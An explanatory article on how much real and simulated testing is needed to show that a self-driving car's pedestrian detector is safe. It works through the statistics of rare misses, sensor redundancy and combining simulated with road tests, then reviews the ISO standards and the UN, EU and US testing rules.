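If a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. When there are no misses, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no misses in 300 encounters, the limit is 1%. A limit of one in a million requires three million encounters with no misses, or 4.7 million with one miss.

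The rule works only if the test encounters have the same mix of people, roads and weather as the detector will meet in use. It also applies to only one version of the detector. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, a software change can require new evidence.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same arithmetic to whole vehicles. US drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. These are the distances an automated fleet would need:

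| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

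A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove a vehicle is safe by test driving it before release.

An improvement larger than 20% would take fewer miles to show. If a fleet really had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give an 80% chance of showing that it was safer. Fleets have also grown, and Waymo's cars have driven 271 million driverless miles. But they were carrying passengers during those miles, so the evidence came after the decision to release them. Kalra and Paddock had expected this, and recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

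Another objection is that the calculation ignores what engineers know before road testing begins, such as the results of component tests and simulations. Counting that evidence would shorten the required test distance, but only as far as the evidence is reliable, and for a detector trained in simulation, the reliability of simulated results is in dispute.

Distance driven is also an indirect measure of a detector, because a car can drive many miles without meeting a pedestrian. Counting encounters with pedestrians is more direct, if engineers count them correctly.

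### Frames and encounters

Published miss rates usually count single frames, so they don't show how often a detector misses the same pedestrian in frame after frame. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians per frame, and the car has five frames in which to react. The chance of missing a pedestrian in all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, if the misses are independent, but 1 in 10 if the detector misses the same people in every frame.

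Even a small group of hard cases can raise the chance of missing a pedestrian in all five frames far above 1 in 100,000. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, and the detector misses them in 90% of frames and everyone else in about 9.2%. The average miss rate is still 10% per frame. But the detector misses a pedestrian from the hard group in all five frames with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it misses about 1 in 170 pedestrians overall, nearly all of them from the hard group.

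Misses caused by a domain gap tend to recur across consecutive frames. Sensor noise changes from one frame to the next, so it may hide a person in one image and not in the next. But a wheelchair, a crouching posture or a reflective jacket stays the same throughout the encounter, and if the simulated training data lacked it, the detector may miss the person in every frame. Filtering over time removes many isolated errors but does little about these repeated misses.

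Counting frames as encounters also exaggerates the evidence. A camera taking ten images a second records three million frames in 83 hours. If each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, those frames contain at most 60,000 encounters, and a perfect result limits the miss rate to 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in a million. The limit is weaker still if many encounters took place on the same street on the same evening.

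### How much another sensor helps

Suppose a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each miss 1 in 100 pedestrians over a whole encounter. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(LiDAR misses, given that the camera misses)

If a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. But if the LiDAR detector misses a fifth of the pedestrians the camera detector misses, both will miss 1 in 500.

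LiDAR supplies its own light and radar also works in the dark, so either may still detect a person the camera misses at night. However, fog weakens both the camera image and the laser echo, and a child is a small target for every sensor. A second camera network trained on the same simulated people would probably help least, because its training data has the same omissions.

The benefit also depends on how the software combines the sensors. If either detector can trigger the brakes, the car misses fewer people but brakes for false alarms from both. If both must agree, as in SMIRK, two sensors that each independently miss 1 in 100 pedestrians would together miss about 2 in 100. Extra sensors may not help if they feed the same faulty software, as in the 2018 Uber crash.

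Engineers can't avoid millions of encounters by testing each sensor separately and multiplying the miss rates. The multiplication assumes that the sensors' misses are independent, and checking that takes as much data as testing the pair. Suppose the camera misses 1 person in 100. To show that the LiDAR misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses, engineers need 300 such people and no LiDAR misses, which takes about 30,000 encounters. The 3/n rule gives the same number for testing the pair directly against a target of 1 in 10,000.

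### Combining many simulated tests with a few real ones

Importance sampling makes simulated tests more efficient by running dangerous cases more often than they really occur, then weighting each result to correct for this. The weight is the case's real frequency divided by its frequency in the tests. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 10,000 crouches at the kerb at dusk. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians would probably include no such person, so engineers make this case half of their 1,000 simulated tests. Each crouching test gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If the detector misses 100 of the 500 crouching people, those misses add 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 50,000, to the overall miss rate.

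Importance sampling requires the real-world frequency of each situation, which simulation cannot supply. If 1 pedestrian in 1,000 crouches at dusk, rather than 1 in 10,000, those cases contribute ten times as much to the estimated miss rate. The method also assumes that the detector misses pedestrians as often in simulation as it would in the same situations on real roads.

Prediction-powered inference uses real tests to correct the simulated ones. Engineers run a large number of simulated tests and repeat a few on the road under matching conditions. In its basic form, the estimate is

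failure rate in all simulated tests + (real failure rate − simulated failure rate) in the matched tests

In 200 matched tests, the invented braking system from the earlier comparison of simulated and road tests failed 14 times on the road (7%) and 12 times in simulation (6%), but only six failures occurred in both. If engineers run another 20,000 simulated tests and the system fails 5% of them, the corrected estimate of its road failure rate is 5% + (7% − 6%), or 6%.

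The correction removes the simulator's average error, but it is estimated from only 200 road tests. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance errors, is 1.9 percentage points for the combined estimate and 1.8 for the road tests alone. Adding 20,000 simulated tests makes the estimate slightly less certain because a test's result in this simulator so often differs from its result on the road.

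The method of control variates avoids this loss by giving the simulated results less weight:

real failure rate + λ × (rate in all simulated tests − simulated rate in the matched tests)

The best λ is roughly the covariance of the real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones. Here it is 0.46, so the estimate is 7% + 0.46 × (5% − 6%), or about 6.5%. The standard error falls to 1.6 points, the same as about 244 road tests alone would give. The 20,000 simulated tests therefore reduced the standard error as much as about 44 more road tests would have.

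A more faithful simulator would help much more. If the system failed 14 tests in simulation and 14 on the road, and 13 of the failures matched, the combined data would be as informative as more than 1,200 road tests. The value of simulation depends on how well it predicts individual failures.

### When the simulator is wrong about rare cases

A simulator that matches the road in ordinary cases may still be wrong about rare ones. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 10,000 wears reflective strips at night, and the car always misses these pedestrians. The simulator draws the strips as ordinary fabric, so the simulated car brakes. The 200 matched tests have only a 2% chance of including such a pedestrian. If they include none, the correction does not account for the fault, and more simulated tests only make the wrong estimate of the miss rate look more precise. The real miss rate is at least 1 in 10,000,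 which is 100 times the target of one in a million.

The 3/n rule also applies to these disagreements. If 200 matched tests include none in which the car passes in simulation and fails on the road, such cases could still make up as many as 1.5% of encounters. Showing that they occur in no more than one in a million encounters would take three million matched tests without a single such case, so simulation does not remove the need for extensive road testing.

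Targeted real tests can reduce the amount of real data needed for known rare cases. If engineers know that reflective strips appear in 1 in 10,000 pedestrian encounters, they can stage 300 such encounters on a track with dummies. If the detector misses none, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for that case is 1%, so the case adds at most one in a million to the overall miss rate. This figure depends on the frequency being right and on the dummies resembling real people closely enough. Targeted tests can't cover rare cases that nobody has thought of, and ordinary encounters still need a very large real sample, though they are the easiest to collect.

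### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software crash. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without such a malfunction, as when a detector misses a wheelchair user because its training data contained no wheelchair users. ISO 21448 was still a draft when Borg and colleagues described it, but ISO published it as a full standard in 2022.

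Under ISO 21448, engineers specify what the system should do, identify how it could cause harm, and look for conditions that could trigger it, such as low sun. They test the dangerous scenarios they know about and then search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process. The manufacturer has to choose and justify the acceptable level of risk, because the standard does not set a limit such as one miss in a million.

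ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI. It covers an AI component's requirements, its training and test data, and its monitoring after release. It also requires an argument that connects the evidence to a safety claim. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can issue before experts agree on a full standard. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

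Neither standard specifies exactly what evidence to collect. For SMIRK's safety case, Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a more detailed method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence, even for a system as limited as SMIRK. One stage requires test data that had no influence on training. New images from the same simulator satisfy that requirement, so a safety case for real roads would also need real test data.

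### UN and EU rules on virtual testing

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says the rules start in January 2027, but countries must still write the technical regulation into their own law.

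Manufacturers must present structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk and must monitor it in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The proposed technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines simulated, track and road tests with a safety case, so simulation alone would not meet it.

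The credibility of the simulated tests is less settled. A proposal of 10 June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has explained that assessors may use simulation for their own confirmatory tests, and that it expects these tests to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. An assessor of a pedestrian detector could learn from this documentation that the simulator has no reflective clothing or only one wheelchair, but not how closely the simulated results must match the real ones.

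Officials and industry representatives met in May 2026 to discuss extending virtual testing to other UN vehicle rules. They still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, among other matters, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the June rules, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) it cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

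Since 2022, EU Regulation 2022/1426 has let manufacturers use simulated tests if they show what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, that its models and software are correct, that its users are properly trained, and that it suits the purpose. Manufacturers must compare simulated results with physical tests and estimate the uncertainty. For a pedestrian detector, the comparison would have to include rare types of pedestrian and rare conditions, or it would leave the domain gap largely untested.

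*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 and removed the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The manufacturer must name the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the car must stop for an object of that size placed, for example, behind a curve on a ramp. This requirement comes closer to testing the detector than most of the general requirements do, although the manufacturer chooses the size.

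### The US rule on braking at night

The US rule in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets track tests for the finished car and has no requirements for training data or simulation. In darkness of 0.2 lux or less, a car driving at up to 60 km/h must pass an adult dummy test without touching the dummy as it crosses the road. The same applies at up to 55 km/h when the dummy stands in the car's path, and at up to 65 km/h when it walks along the road. The car must pass each test with low beams and again with high beams.

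These are hard tests for current cars, but they cover few rare conditions. They take place on dry roads, without rain or fog. The child dummy, which steps out from behind parked cars, appears only in daylight. None of the listed tests varies the dummy's clothing. The rule tests for unnecessary braking only with a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars, so a detector that often mistakes bollards for people could pass.

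The rule has existed since May 2024, and most manufacturers have to comply from September 2029. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that carmakers challenged it in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since the following month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the change "an unnecessary delay", according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA finalizes the change.
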